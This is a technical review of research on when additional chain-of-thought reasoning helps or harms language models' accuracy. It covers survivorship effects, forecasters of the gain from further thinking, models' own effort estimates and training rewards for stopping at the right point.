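For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It wrote one chain of up to 4,096 tokens for each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Every 512 tokens, the researchers copied the chain, ended the copy's thinking and prompted it for an answer, while the original continued unaffected. For each chain that had a correct answer by token 2,048, they selected the first point where it had one, regardless of how the chain ended. This gave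 379 points, and the model continued four more times from each.

The current answer was right at all 379 points, so continuing could only leave accuracy unchanged or lower it. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations ended with the right answer at 348 points, and all four ended with a wrong one at only three.

The 3.6 points are better read as what a model would save by stopping at these places in its reasoning if it somehow knew that its answer was right. They are not the average value of thinking, because the sample leaves out every chain whose current answer was wrong and might have been repaired. The researchers could see both gains and losses when they gave the same model a budget of 16,384 tokens on the 367 harder problems. Final accuracy was 80.9%, against 75.7% when they cut the same chains off at 4,096 tokens.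 The share of chains that were right early and wrong at the end rose from 2.5% to 3.3%.

The losses are also concentrated in a small number of problems. The researchers had the model write eight new chains for each of those 367 problems, and 100 of the 2,936 chains had a right answer by token 2,048 but ended wrong. Ten problems produced 40 of those 100 chains. On five problems, at least five of the eight chains lost a right answer. If every problem carried the same risk, even one such problem would be very unlikely. Similarly, 12 of the 379 points came from chains that had originally ended wrong, and new continuations from those 12 kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, versus 98.0% for the rest.

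The average loss describes very few actual chains, because the risk of continuing is close to zero on most problems and about 50% on a few. Knowing the problem would help a model predict a loss, but only partly, since the problem accounts for about a quarter of the variation and the rest is between chains on the same problem.

This leaves little accuracy for early stopping to recover. The oracle from the first section, which can see the correct answers, raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% on 110 test chains for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 77.5% to 80.0% on 80 chains for a 7-billion-parameter one. Each gain amounts to two more chains ending with a correct answer, and both confidence intervals reach down to zero. The estimate is rough, but it fits the larger experiments.

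### Why other estimates of the loss are higher

The results are quite different for models that answer questions about images. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on six sets of questions about diagrams, photographs and mathematical figures, and prompted for an answer after every line of reasoning. An oracle that stopped at the first correct answer scored nearly 10 points higher on average than the models did normally. One model, MM-Eureka, scored 75.8% on a multiple-choice set without thinking and 76.4% with it, while the oracle scored 86.0%. Thinking barely improved MM-Eureka's score on that set, although the model reached a correct answer at some point on another tenth of the questions.

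These models probably lose more right answers. A model can misread a picture on a second look, which it can't do with a problem in plain text. Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 chains that had lost a right answer and found that the main causes were faulty logic and misreadings of the image. Calculation errors explained only a small fraction.

But the oracle's score also includes luck. If a model is guessing on a yes/no question and switches between the two answers as it goes, its real accuracy is 50%, but an oracle that may stop it at any line will score nearly 100%. No real stopping rule could recover that difference, because the correct answers are only guesses. Checking more often will find more of these accidental successes. Zhou and colleagues saw a little of this when they checked the same 240 chains at different intervals, counting five lost answers when they checked every 1,024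 or 512 tokens and seven when they checked every 256.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost right answers on 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. If luck explained the losses, they should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where a random guess is more often right. The result is good evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the 10 points is luck, because the two formats also contain different questions. A model has more chances to end up wrong on harder questions.

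The effect of more thinking also depends on the subject. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a gap between the best stopping point and the end of the chain of only 1.8 points on MATH-500, but 17.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Some of the gap is noise, since the average gap shrank as they sampled more answers at each stopping point.

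### A planted mistake

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the model abandon right answers. They inserted a short passage into its reasoning at 90 of the points where it had the right answer. The passage stated that there was an earlier error and gave a specific wrong answer as the correct one. Where possible, this was the model's most common wrong answer to that problem. Otherwise, it was the right answer plus one.

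When the model had to answer immediately after the planted passage, only 32.2% of its answers were correct, and 64.4% repeated the planted number. When it was allowed to continue, 93.6% of its final answers were correct and only 5.0% gave the planted number. Continuing from the same points without the planted passage, it was correct 94.4% of the time.

The passage cut p to 32.2% while q stayed at about 94%, so running to the end raised the chance of a correct answer by about 61 points, before accounting for the extra tokens. A stopping rule based only on the current answer could not detect this gain, so it might stop there and probably fail on a problem the model would almost certainly have solved. A final-answer forecast would hardly have changed during the passage.

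The effect depended on the passage's content. In a companion test, inserting a statement that the current answer was wrong, without offering another, did no measurable harm, even in a very small model. Forced answers were still right 91.7% of the time. Final answers were right 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.8% without the passage, a difference within the margin of error.

The 32.2% may not reflect the model's belief. The forced answer came directly after a sentence containing the planted number, so the model may have mostly repeated the last candidate it read. Stop-now accuracy always depends partly on how the researchers ask for the answer. In another check, they cut off 160 chains, closed the thinking and let the model keep writing without prompting it for an answer. It gave none in 69% of cases. When it did answer, that answer and the forced one were both right or both wrong 85.7%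 of the time, about what one would expect from a decent measurement. The dependence on how the model is asked is not a flaw for a stopping rule, because a rule that ends a chain has to get an answer from the model somehow, and p measures how good that answer will be.

### Longer chains and harder problems

Many claims that thinking too long is harmful start from a graph of accuracy at each length among the chains still running. Beyond some length, accuracy falls. This can happen even if no answer changes, so the fall alone does not show that models are ruining their answers.

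Suppose four chains are running and three currently have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. If two of the correct chains finish, one right and one wrong chain remain. Accuracy among running chains falls to 50%, but only because the easy problems have left the sample.

Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. Let M(T) be the accuracy of forced answers at T tokens among chains still running then. For a later length T′:

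M(T′) − M(T) = (change in accuracy, from T to T′, of the chains still running at T′) + (accuracy at T of the chains still running at T′ − accuracy at T of all chains running at T)

The first bracket follows the same chains over time, so it measures what thinking did to their answers. It equals the share of those chains that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. The second bracket compares different groups of chains at the same moment, so it measures only who has left. This is the survivorship decomposition. Applied to the stretch from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens on MATH-500, it gives these results, in percentage points:

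| Model | Change among running chains | Due to answers changing | Due to chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In all six models the chains that kept going got better. Wherever the curve fell, it fell because chains with right answers had finished.

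Returns diminish as thinking continues. For the smallest model, the chains still running gained 21.5 points between tokens 512 and 1,024, then 11.0 points over the next 512 tokens and 6.7 over the 512 after that. The last four intervals brought 3.6, 2.1, 3.5 and −0.7 points. At λ = 0.00001, the penalty for each interval is about half a point, so the average gain exceeded the penalty in every interval except the last. At ten times that λ, the penalty exceeded the average gain in all of the last four intervals.

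The evidence is weaker for very long chains. From 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the smallest model's chains that were still running gained an estimated 7.9 points, but the confidence interval is −4.4 to +21.8, so the extra thinking may well help but could also do some harm.

### When a model has to keep thinking

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *When More Thinking Hurts* (the lead author is a different Zhou). They tested two models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, mainly on 60 problems from the AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. They set 32 thinking budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the budget, they cut it off and took its answer.

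DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 46.5% at 4,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The main reported result is that beyond roughly 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. After 12,000 tokens, there were reportedly 79 harmful changes and 24 helpful ones.

Every problem stays in the sample at every budget, so the survivorship term (the second bracket in the decomposition) is zero, and the whole change in accuracy comes from answers changing.

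But the same identity shows that the reported counts can't be right as described. On a fixed set of problems, helpful changes minus harmful ones must equal the change in the number of right answers, however often the model changes its answer. The counts after 12,000 tokens imply 55 fewer right answers, but the model had only about 33 to lose. The counts after 8,000 tokens are 43 helpful and 61 harmful, which implies a large drop, yet accuracy was a point higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000. The paper also lists fewer harmful changes after 1,000 tokens (31) than after 12,000, although the period after 1,000 tokens includes the period after 12,000.

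The accuracy figures are therefore the safer evidence, and they show accuracy leveling off more than collapsing. DeepSeek-R1-32B's drop of 0.9 points is about half of one AIME problem, and s1-32B's drop of 1.8 points over the same range is about one problem. The strongest evidence of real harm is on GPQA-Diamond, where DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a loss of about five of the 198 questions.

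The final-answer forecast assumes a particular way of continuing, and models don't usually continue by being told to wait after trying to finish. A decline in accuracy under forced budgets, even if real, would therefore not measure the effect of further thinking in ordinary use. Guan and colleagues found that what appears to be the same model averages about 11,000 tokens on AIME problems when left alone. Its accuracy under forced budgets peaked at 12,000 tokens. This suggests that the model stops at roughly the right length on average, and that any harm begins when it is forced to continue.

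*When More Thinking Hurts* addresses this objection with a check that doesn't force the length of the chains. When DeepSeek-R1-32B chose its own length, it got 71.9% of problems right with chains under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% with chains over 12,000. But survivorship, or something very close to it, can explain this whole difference, because the long chains belong to different and mostly harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern across the smallest model's chains, with accuracy falling by 9.1 points for every 512 tokens of length. Most of this fall came from chains that hit the token limit before finishing. Among chains that ended by themselves, the fall was 2.4 points.

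Models do still sometimes abandon right answers as they reason further. *When More Thinking Hurts* describes a counting problem that DeepSeek-R1-32B had solved correctly by 4,000 tokens, with an answer of 220. By 8,000 tokens, it had reconsidered the boundary cases because of possible overcounting and changed its answer to 198. In a hand-checked sample of 80 harmful changes, about two thirds involved explicit reconsideration of this kind. These examples don't show how often such reconsideration corrects a wrong answer, or how often a model returns to a right answer it had abandoned. In the smallest model that Zhou and colleagues studied, 10.9% of chains on the harder problems went from right to wrong at some checkpoint, but most of them had returned to the right answer by the end.

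The best length also varies a lot with difficulty. In the forced-budget experiment on MATH-500, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and 7,500 on the hardest. A single budget for all problems will waste tokens on some and be too small for others, even if more thinking never turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Effort levels in frontier models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. The best comparison for larger commercial models is *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a Meta benchmark of 820 original problems that need several kinds of reasoning but little specialist knowledge. Patel et al. ran 11 models at more than one effort level, usually five times per problem. The scores estimate ability, adjusted for the difficulty of each problem, in logits (a scale based on log-odds). They span about three logits across the leaderboard, and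 most have a margin of error of about 0.05.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Pro | – | 1.550 | 1.619 | 1.631 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.028 | 1.347 | 1.472 | – |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.596 | 1.045 | 1.214 | 1.227 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.140 | 0.759 | 1.064 | – |
| GPT 5 | −0.043 | 0.360 | 0.578 | – |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | −0.761 | −0.127 | −0.021 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 FL | −0.909 | −0.627 | −0.027 | – |

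No step up in effort lowered any model's score. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.924 from low to high, more than a quarter of the leaderboard's range. GPT 5.4 gained 0.449 from low to medium, 0.169 from medium to high, and 0.013 from high to extra high, the last too small to distinguish from zero. Most models show the same diminishing returns, but Gemini 3.1 FL gained twice as much from its second step as from its first, so a new model may not follow this pattern.

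The gains depend on the type of problem. Going from low to high effort added about 0.8 on problems labelled as temporal or intuitive reasoning, and between 0.33 and 0.37 on those labelled geography, chemistry or web search. This makes sense, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't usually work it out by thinking.

These scores slightly overstate performance at the highest effort levels, because long chains are more likely to time out or get cut off, and Patel and colleagues treat such attempts as missing instead of wrong. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but a user still pays for a long chain that returns nothing. GPT 5.4 failed to return a usable answer in 2.3% of attempts at extra-high effort. Its plain average score fell from 0.620 at high effort to 0.616 at extra high, while its estimated ability rose slightly. Going from high to extra-high effort brought no measurable benefit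 and raised the risk of a blank response.

An effort level also applies to a whole set of problems, and averages over 820 of them can't show what more thinking would do for one chain at one point. An average gain of 0.169 may combine large improvements on some problems with lost answers on others, much as the smallest model's average loss came largely from a few problems. To choose well how much to think about a given problem, a model would need to forecast its own gain on that problem.

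## Can a model forecast the gain from more thinking?

Researchers have built several forecasters of the gain from more thinking, and they work well enough to save computation. Most read a model's internals while it thinks. When researchers instead ask a model to estimate its own effort in words, the estimates are often poor. However, most published accuracy figures measure how well a forecaster predicts success, which is easier than predicting the gain from more thinking.

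### Would a fresh start do better?

Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024) built an early forecaster in *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to answer "Would you do better if you started over?" about its own full or partial responses. The probability it gives to "No" is the forecast. To create training data, they had the model generate pairs of responses to the same prompts and used a separate scoring model to compare them. They labeled a response "No" if it won or tied. About 40% of pairs tied, so a fresh attempt was clearly better only about 30% of the time.

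On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the trained model got 84.2% right with one attempt and 91.0% when it picked the best of 16. When it used the forecast to decide whether to try again, it got 89.2% right, achieving 74% of that gain with an average of 1.2 attempts.

They also used the scoring model to decide when to try again. It was better than Llama at picking the best of 16 responses (92.6%), but little better than random at deciding whether to make another attempt. The scoring model can identify a poor answer, but another attempt is worthwhile only if the model making it is likely to do better. A forecast of the gain therefore has to account for which model will make that attempt.

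### Re-FORC forecasts a curve

Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *Re-FORC*, forecast the benefit of continuing the same chain. They predict the expected reward if the model thinks for t more tokens and then answers:

ψ(t | x, z, π) = E[ R(x, y) ]

Here x is the problem, z is the chain so far, and y is the answer the model gives after the extra thinking. R is 1 if y is right and 0 if it is wrong. The policy π is how the model chooses each next token. ψ(0) is the accuracy if the model stops now. The forecast gain from t more tokens is therefore ψ(t) − ψ(0), and subtracting λt gives the value of the computation.

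The forecaster is a small adapter on a frozen Qwen3 model with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. It combines activations from the whole chain so far into one summary, then makes a forecast for each of 17 horizons, from 0 to 8,192 more tokens in steps of 512. Each forecast is a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the range from 0 to 1 according to two parameters, α and β. The mean, α/(α + β), is the predicted reward, and the width shows the uncertainty of the forecast. For example, the mean is 0.75 both when α = 3 and β = 1 and when α = 30 and β = 10, but the second distribution is much narrower.

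To make training data, Zabounidis and colleagues had the model write full chains of up to 8,192 tokens, cut each chain every 512 tokens, and made the model answer from every cut. They could use each answer several times. For example, an answer from the cut at token 3,072 shows the result of stopping there, of thinking for 1,024 more tokens from token 2,048, and of thinking for 2,048 more from token 1,024. A full-length chain has 17 such points, counting its start and end, which give 153 combinations of starting point and horizon. Generating new continuations for each combination would have taken far more computation.

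On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the forecasts improved as the chain progressed. When Zabounidis and colleagues used them to stop chains, the 4-billion-parameter model needed 26% less compute than with fixed token limits to reach the same accuracy, and 21% less than with DeepConf, which stops a chain when the model's confidence in its recent tokens drops. At equal compute, accuracy was at most about four points higher than with fixed limits for each model size. When the penalty per token was high, the system also used a smaller share of its tokens on the hardest problems, which makes sense if the model was unlikely to solve them anyway.

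These savings are better evidence of whether a model can forecast the gain than the accuracy of its forecasts, because the accuracy measures compare predicted reward with actual reward. A forecaster could do well on them just by recognizing hard problems. Suppose more thinking would raise the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 92% on one problem and from 20% to 30% on another. A forecaster that predicts 91% for the first and 25% for the second at every horizon is never off by more than five points, but it predicts no gain on either.

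Zhou and colleagues tried to directly predict changes in stop-now accuracy, and stopped a chain when the predicted losses had built up. Accuracy fell from 77.3% to 74.5% in their 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 73.8% in their 7-billion-parameter model. Each drop is only three chains, so the stopping rule may not be harmful, but it evidently didn't pick out the few chains that were about to lose a right answer.

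Zabounidis and colleagues report that their forecaster sometimes predicts more reward than the model can achieve, which wastes tokens. Their training method may contribute, because fitting the Beta distribution by maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee that its mean is right. Suppose every label records a single success or failure as 1 or 0, moved inward by one millionth as in their setup. If the true chance of success is 5%, the best-fitting Beta distribution has a mean of about 18%. They reduce this problem by averaging several samples per label, but it could remain where those averages are still close to 0 or 1.

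### ZIP-RC forecasts the ending and the length

*Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces ZIP-RC, a method that gets a forecast from scores the model already computes. Before writing each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, including some reserved tokens that it never uses. ZIP-RC trains the scores of these unused tokens to represent the forecast. Each of these tokens stands for one cell in a grid, such as "a final reward near 1, with 1,024 to 2,048 tokens left". Converting their scores to probabilities gives a joint distribution over the final reward and the remaining length. The system blocks these tokens from appearing in the text, and the forecast requires no added components or extra pass through the network.

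The training data were about 100,000 of the models' own responses to mathematics problems. The loss has two parts:

loss = −log p(b*, ℓ* | s) + α × KL(π ‖ π_θ)

Here, s is the text so far, and (b*, ℓ*) is the cell matching how that response turned out. A trained verifier estimates the reward. The first part is smaller when the forecast gives that cell more probability. The second part penalizes changes to the model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the next-token probabilities of the model in training, π_θ, have moved from those of the original, π. The weight α (unrelated to the Beta parameter) is usually between 10 and 100.

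The penalty is needed because the labels describe how the original model's responses ended. If training changed how the model reasons, the forecasts would describe the original model instead of the trained one. With a penalty weight of 10, the divergence settled at about 0.005, but without the penalty the policy eventually changed.

To test the forecasts made at the start of a response, Manvi and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer each competition problem 256 times and compared the results with the predicted distribution. The total variation distance was 0.46, meaning that about 46% of the predicted probability was in the wrong cells. They call this relatively close, which seems generous, although the measure is harsh because it treats a prediction one cell away as no better than one at the far end of the grid. At the end of a response, when there was no more thinking to predict, the forecast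 correctly classified 88% of answers as right or wrong and identified 82% of the wrong ones.

ZIP-RC uses the forecasts to manage up to eight attempts at a problem, choosing which to continue, which to drop and whether to start more. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B scored 65.8% with ZIP-RC and 53.1% with majority voting, which takes the most common answer from three attempts. Their resource use was almost equal, at 1.43 and 1.40 times that of a single attempt. On a mixed set of mostly easier problems, the scores were 92.2% and 91.0%. The measure of resource use puts 90% of the weight on waiting time and 10% on compute, so the two methods may have used different numbers of tokens. ZIP-RC also beat majority voting in runs where only compute counted.

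The predicted reward was a less reliable guide on its own. When the researchers dropped every attempt whose predicted reward fell below 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.3% on AIME, about ten points worse than voting. On hard problems, most attempts probably have low predicted rewards, so a fixed threshold removes some that are worth finishing. With another model, LFM2-1.2B, however, the same rule beat voting on AIME by 57.5% to 49.6%.

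### What each forecast leaves out

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) presents CRATER, a forecaster that uses only the text of the question and none of the chain. For each of ten model configurations, it predicts the probability that a response will be correct, incorrect or unfinished at any given token budget. In a test with hypothetical token prices, using CRATER to choose the model and budget cost 53% less than a strong comparison method, while 96.4% of responses finished correctly, compared with 97.3% for the other method.

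| Forecaster | What it predicts | Includes stop-now accuracy? | Includes remaining length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart question | Whether a fresh attempt would do better | No | No |
| Re-FORC | Expected reward after t more tokens | Yes, at t = 0 | No |
| ZIP-RC | Final reward and remaining length, jointly | No | Yes |
| CRATER | Right, wrong or unfinished at each budget | No | Yes |

CRATER would be a useful baseline for the other methods. A forecaster that reads activations but can't beat one that reads only the question has probably learned which questions are hard and nothing about how the model is progressing. The published comparisons for Re-FORC and ZIP-RC don't include a question-only forecaster.

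For a single chain, ZIP-RC gives the final-answer forecast and the expected remaining tokens but not p, the accuracy if the chain stopped now, so it couldn't show which of the two chains from the first section to stop. ZIP-RC also assigns no value to an attempt that it cuts short. This is reasonable when other attempts are still running, but a single chain can stop and give its current answer. To use ZIP-RC on a single chain, developers would have to add an estimate of p, perhaps by training another output to predict it.

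Re-FORC provides p directly, and its curve can also show gains that later disappear, which a forecast of the final answer would miss. The curve still undervalues thinking somewhat, because each point is a forecast for a model that commits to a fixed number of extra tokens. In the yes/no example, committing to both checks is worthwhile only if the penalty per check is at most 2.4 points, compared with about 3.2 if the model runs the second only when needed. The true value of continuing is therefore at least the best net gain on an accurate curve. Zabounidis and colleagues instead use an index rule from search theory, which is most useful when there are several chains to choose from.

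### Do reasoning models already know when to stop?

In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models do know when to stop, but that the usual way of generating text hides it. They recorded where the right answer first appeared in correct responses from three models, and in over half of the responses it appeared before the final step. In one example, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. This measure relies on hindsight, though, because it counts everything after the right answer as waste, even when the model is checking that answer.

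Their main evidence comes from a search over several chains at once. After each token, the search keeps the chains whose text is most probable under the model, measured by average log-probability per token. It stops when one of these chains finishes its thinking. On 100 problems from MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model that kept four chains got 92% right with responses averaging 2,609 tokens. Ordinary random sampling got 84% right with 3,419 tokens. When the search ranked chains by the probability of their newest token alone, accuracy was only 79%.

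Huang and colleagues also found that in chains with high overall probability, the marker that ends thinking ranked first among the candidate tokens as soon as it appeared. They take this as a sign that the model is confident about stopping. Their practical method, SAGE, runs a similar search but adds a whole reasoning step at a time.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit. Elsewhere in the study, the same model scored 91.6% on the whole of MATH-500 without any search, so the 84% baseline looks weak. The token counts also cover only the response that the search selected, not the discarded chains that the model had to generate. Average log-probability measures how likely the text is under the model, not how much more thinking would add. It may well pick out short, correct chains from several candidates without indicating, partway through a single chain, whether the model should stop.

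Further training gave stronger evidence that models can stop sooner. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using SAGE to generate two of the eight attempts in each training group. The model's average response on MATH-500 shrank from 5,640 tokens to 3,015, while accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. Ordinary GRPO reduced responses only to 4,470 tokens, with 93.6% accuracy. After SAGE training, the model wrote these shorter responses without any search.

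Attempts to forecast a model's reasoning from its internal activations have had mixed results. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that activations at the start of a chain predicted its length reliably only when the task had a regular structure. ZIP-RC's forecasts were also much weaker at the start than at the end. These results suggest that much of the useful information appears only as the model works.

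Even a successful readout can be misleading. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that just before a model names an answer, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe that finds the answer there may have detected only the next word, and the model may not yet have decided on its final answer.

Whether training reveals an estimate or creates one also matters. Manvi and colleagues tested a version of ZIP-RC that trained only the model's output layer and left the rest frozen. This version caught 12% of wrong answers, compared with 82% for the full version, and its forecasts were poorly calibrated. Most of the full version's ability to spot errors therefore came from training the rest of the network. Re-FORC shows that a frozen model's activations contain useful information, but Re-FORC's adapter can combine activations from the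 entire chain, whereas the output layer uses only those at the current position.

### Models' own estimates of time and effort

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as debugging code or writing a haiku, and then timed them. The median estimate was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o. GPT-5's estimates tended to be higher for tasks that took longer, with a correlation of 0.55, but the correlation was not significant for two small open models.

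Feedback seemed to help. In a small follow-up, GPT-5 overestimated its time on five tasks by an average factor of 13.2. After Garikaparthi told it how wrong it had been on one task, the factor fell to 2.3 on five new tasks, though some of the improvement may be due to the change of tasks. If the rest came from the feedback, much of GPT-5's error was in scale, which is fairly easy to correct.

Correcting the scale of GPT-5's estimates would not help it tell which of two tasks takes longer. Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two. It apparently judged by how hard the tasks looked. GPT-5 also adjusted its estimates little for how much it was going to think. Its median overestimate fell from 8.9 times at low effort to 3.8 times at high effort, mainly because it took longer and so came closer to its estimate.

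Seconds are a somewhat unfair test, because they depend on hardware and network delays that the model can't observe. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) instead compared GPT-5.4's estimates of its own token use on programming tasks with those of an external predictor trained on past runs. Before a task began, the model's average error was 152,000 tokens, close to the predictor's 144,000. For estimates of the tokens still needed partway through a run, the model's error was 126,000 and the predictor's was 80,000. So the model was much worse than the predictor at using what had happened so far, which is what a decision to stop depends on.

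GPT-5.4 also understated its uncertainty. On a set of repeated tasks, the ranges it predicted before starting should have contained the total 90% of the time but did so only 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the external predictor's ranges.

The errors run in both directions. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents underestimate the tokens they will use, and by more if the prompt doesn't include a worked example. A general tendency to exaggerate can't explain both the low token estimates and the high time estimates. One plausible explanation is that models base their time estimates on how long people take, but underestimate tokens because they don't anticipate how much text they will have to reread as a long task goes on.

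None of these experiments asked models to estimate how much their answers would improve with more thinking. They show that models can be bad at stating the resources further work will require, which also affect whether more thinking is worthwhile. They also used different models and tasks from Re-FORC and ZIP-RC, so they can't establish that the models' internals contained better estimates than the ones they stated. Xi and colleagues provide better evidence of such a gap. They found that a probe was far better calibrated than the same model's stated confidence, but both were estimates of whether answers were correct, not of the gain from more thinking.

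Poor stated estimates may also reflect a lack of training more than a lack of ability. In their 2024 study, Manvi and colleagues also got the forecast by asking the model a question, but they read the probability of its answer instead of asking for a number. When the model used that question to choose among 16 responses, it got 86.7% right on GSM8K before training and 91.0% after.

### A forecast applies to one policy

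All these forecasts apply to a particular model continuing in a particular way, which is why Re-FORC's formula includes π. If developers change the model's weights, its sampling settings or the way they ask for an answer, the true gain can change while the forecaster still predicts the old one.

SAGE training nearly halved the length of Qwen3-8B's responses while accuracy stayed about the same, which shows how large the error could be. A forecaster trained on the old model could still be right about final accuracy on average, but it would predict responses nearly twice as long as the new ones and so overestimate the computation needed to continue. It would probably also underestimate what the next 1,000 tokens could achieve, because the new model reaches its answers sooner. A calibration test based only on final answers would miss both errors.

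Stopping a chain can cause a similar mismatch even if the model's weights don't change. ZIP-RC predicts what will happen if a chain continues normally, but the system may later drop that chain because of a new forecast. ZIP-RC allows for this by including possible cutoffs in its plan and updating the plan at intervals. Re-FORC's forecasts avoid the problem for a single chain, since each one specifies when the thinking will end.

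Keeping a forecaster up to date takes a lot of computation. Zabounidis and colleagues list the computation needed to generate training data as a limitation, because they need several chains for each problem and answers from many points along each chain. For a frozen model, this data has to be collected only once for a given use, but during reinforcement learning the policy changes with every update, so the forecaster has to keep learning to stay as accurate.

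## Can a model be trained to stop at the right point?

Developers can train the model itself to stop at a good point instead of keeping a separate forecaster up to date. Several training rewards have made reasoning chains a quarter to two thirds shorter, usually with no loss of accuracy. But a model that stops well may still be unable to produce an estimate of the value of further thinking. Stopping rules that developers add after training did poorly in a recent audit, especially outside mathematics.

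### Putting a price on the whole chain

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value-of-computation formula into a training reward, which they call RaM:

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ × length(z)

Here x is the question, z is the chain of thought and y is the correct answer. The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The last term penalizes the tokens used, and γ is the penalty per token, measured in log-probability instead of accuracy. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 10% therefore counts as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, although the second improvement adds ten times as much accuracy.

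Training uses a loop called expert iteration. The model writes four chains for each question, and the system scores them and keeps those that score above the average of the four. It can also discard any that led to a wrong answer. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the remaining chains, and the tuned model writes the next batch. They ran five rounds on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

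The term log π(y | x) is the same for all four chains, so subtracting the average removes it. Training therefore compares the chains only with each other, not with answering immediately. This is probably fortunate, because the reward, taken literally, would nearly always favour not thinking at all. With γ set to 0.1 per token, a 150-token chain would lose 15 units, which is more than the gain from raising the correct answer's probability from one in a million to certainty.

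De Sabbata and colleagues compared RaM with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own successful chains without penalizing length. Llama 3.2 3B used 23% fewer tokens with RaM and scored 50.1%, against 47.4% with STaR. Llama 3.1 8B used 32% fewer and scored 63.5%, against 61.9%.

To test whether the models had learned to think selectively, the researchers called a question easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning, and hard otherwise. After RaM training, the smaller model averaged 145 tokens on hard questions and 72 on easy ones, and the larger one averaged 139 and 89. The smaller model's chains were therefore 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% shorter after STaR training. The larger model's chains were 36% shorter on easy questions with both methods. So RaM taught the smaller model to be more selective, but mostly taught the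 larger one to think less on all questions.

### Rewarding progress within a chain

A single reward for a whole chain doesn't show which parts of it helped. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divide the chain into blocks, splitting it at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and add a bonus for the progress each block makes:

progress of a block = p after the block − p before the block

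Here p is the accuracy the model would have if it stopped reasoning now, estimated by ending the chain at that point and having the model answer. The model also gets the usual reward for a correct final answer.

The bonus is a substitute for cumulative regret, which can't be optimized directly. Cumulative regret is the gap between the model's stop-now accuracy and the best achievable accuracy, added up over all the blocks. Suppose two chains both end with 90% accuracy after four blocks. The first chain's accuracy after each block is 50%, 80%, 90% and 90%, and the second's is 10%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Compared with a perfect reasoner, which would have 100% accuracy after every block, the first has a regret of 0.9 and the second has a regret of 2.7. A reward for the final answer treats the two chains alike, but the first would be much more accurate if a user stopped them early. The method has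 no token price, and it suits a user who doesn't know in advance how many tokens will be available.

In this formula, each block earns a bonus only for its immediate effect on p. The first of the two checks in the earlier yes/no example would earn nothing, even though the second check is useless without it. The formula has the same weakness as looking only one step ahead, and the reward for the final answer has to compensate for it.

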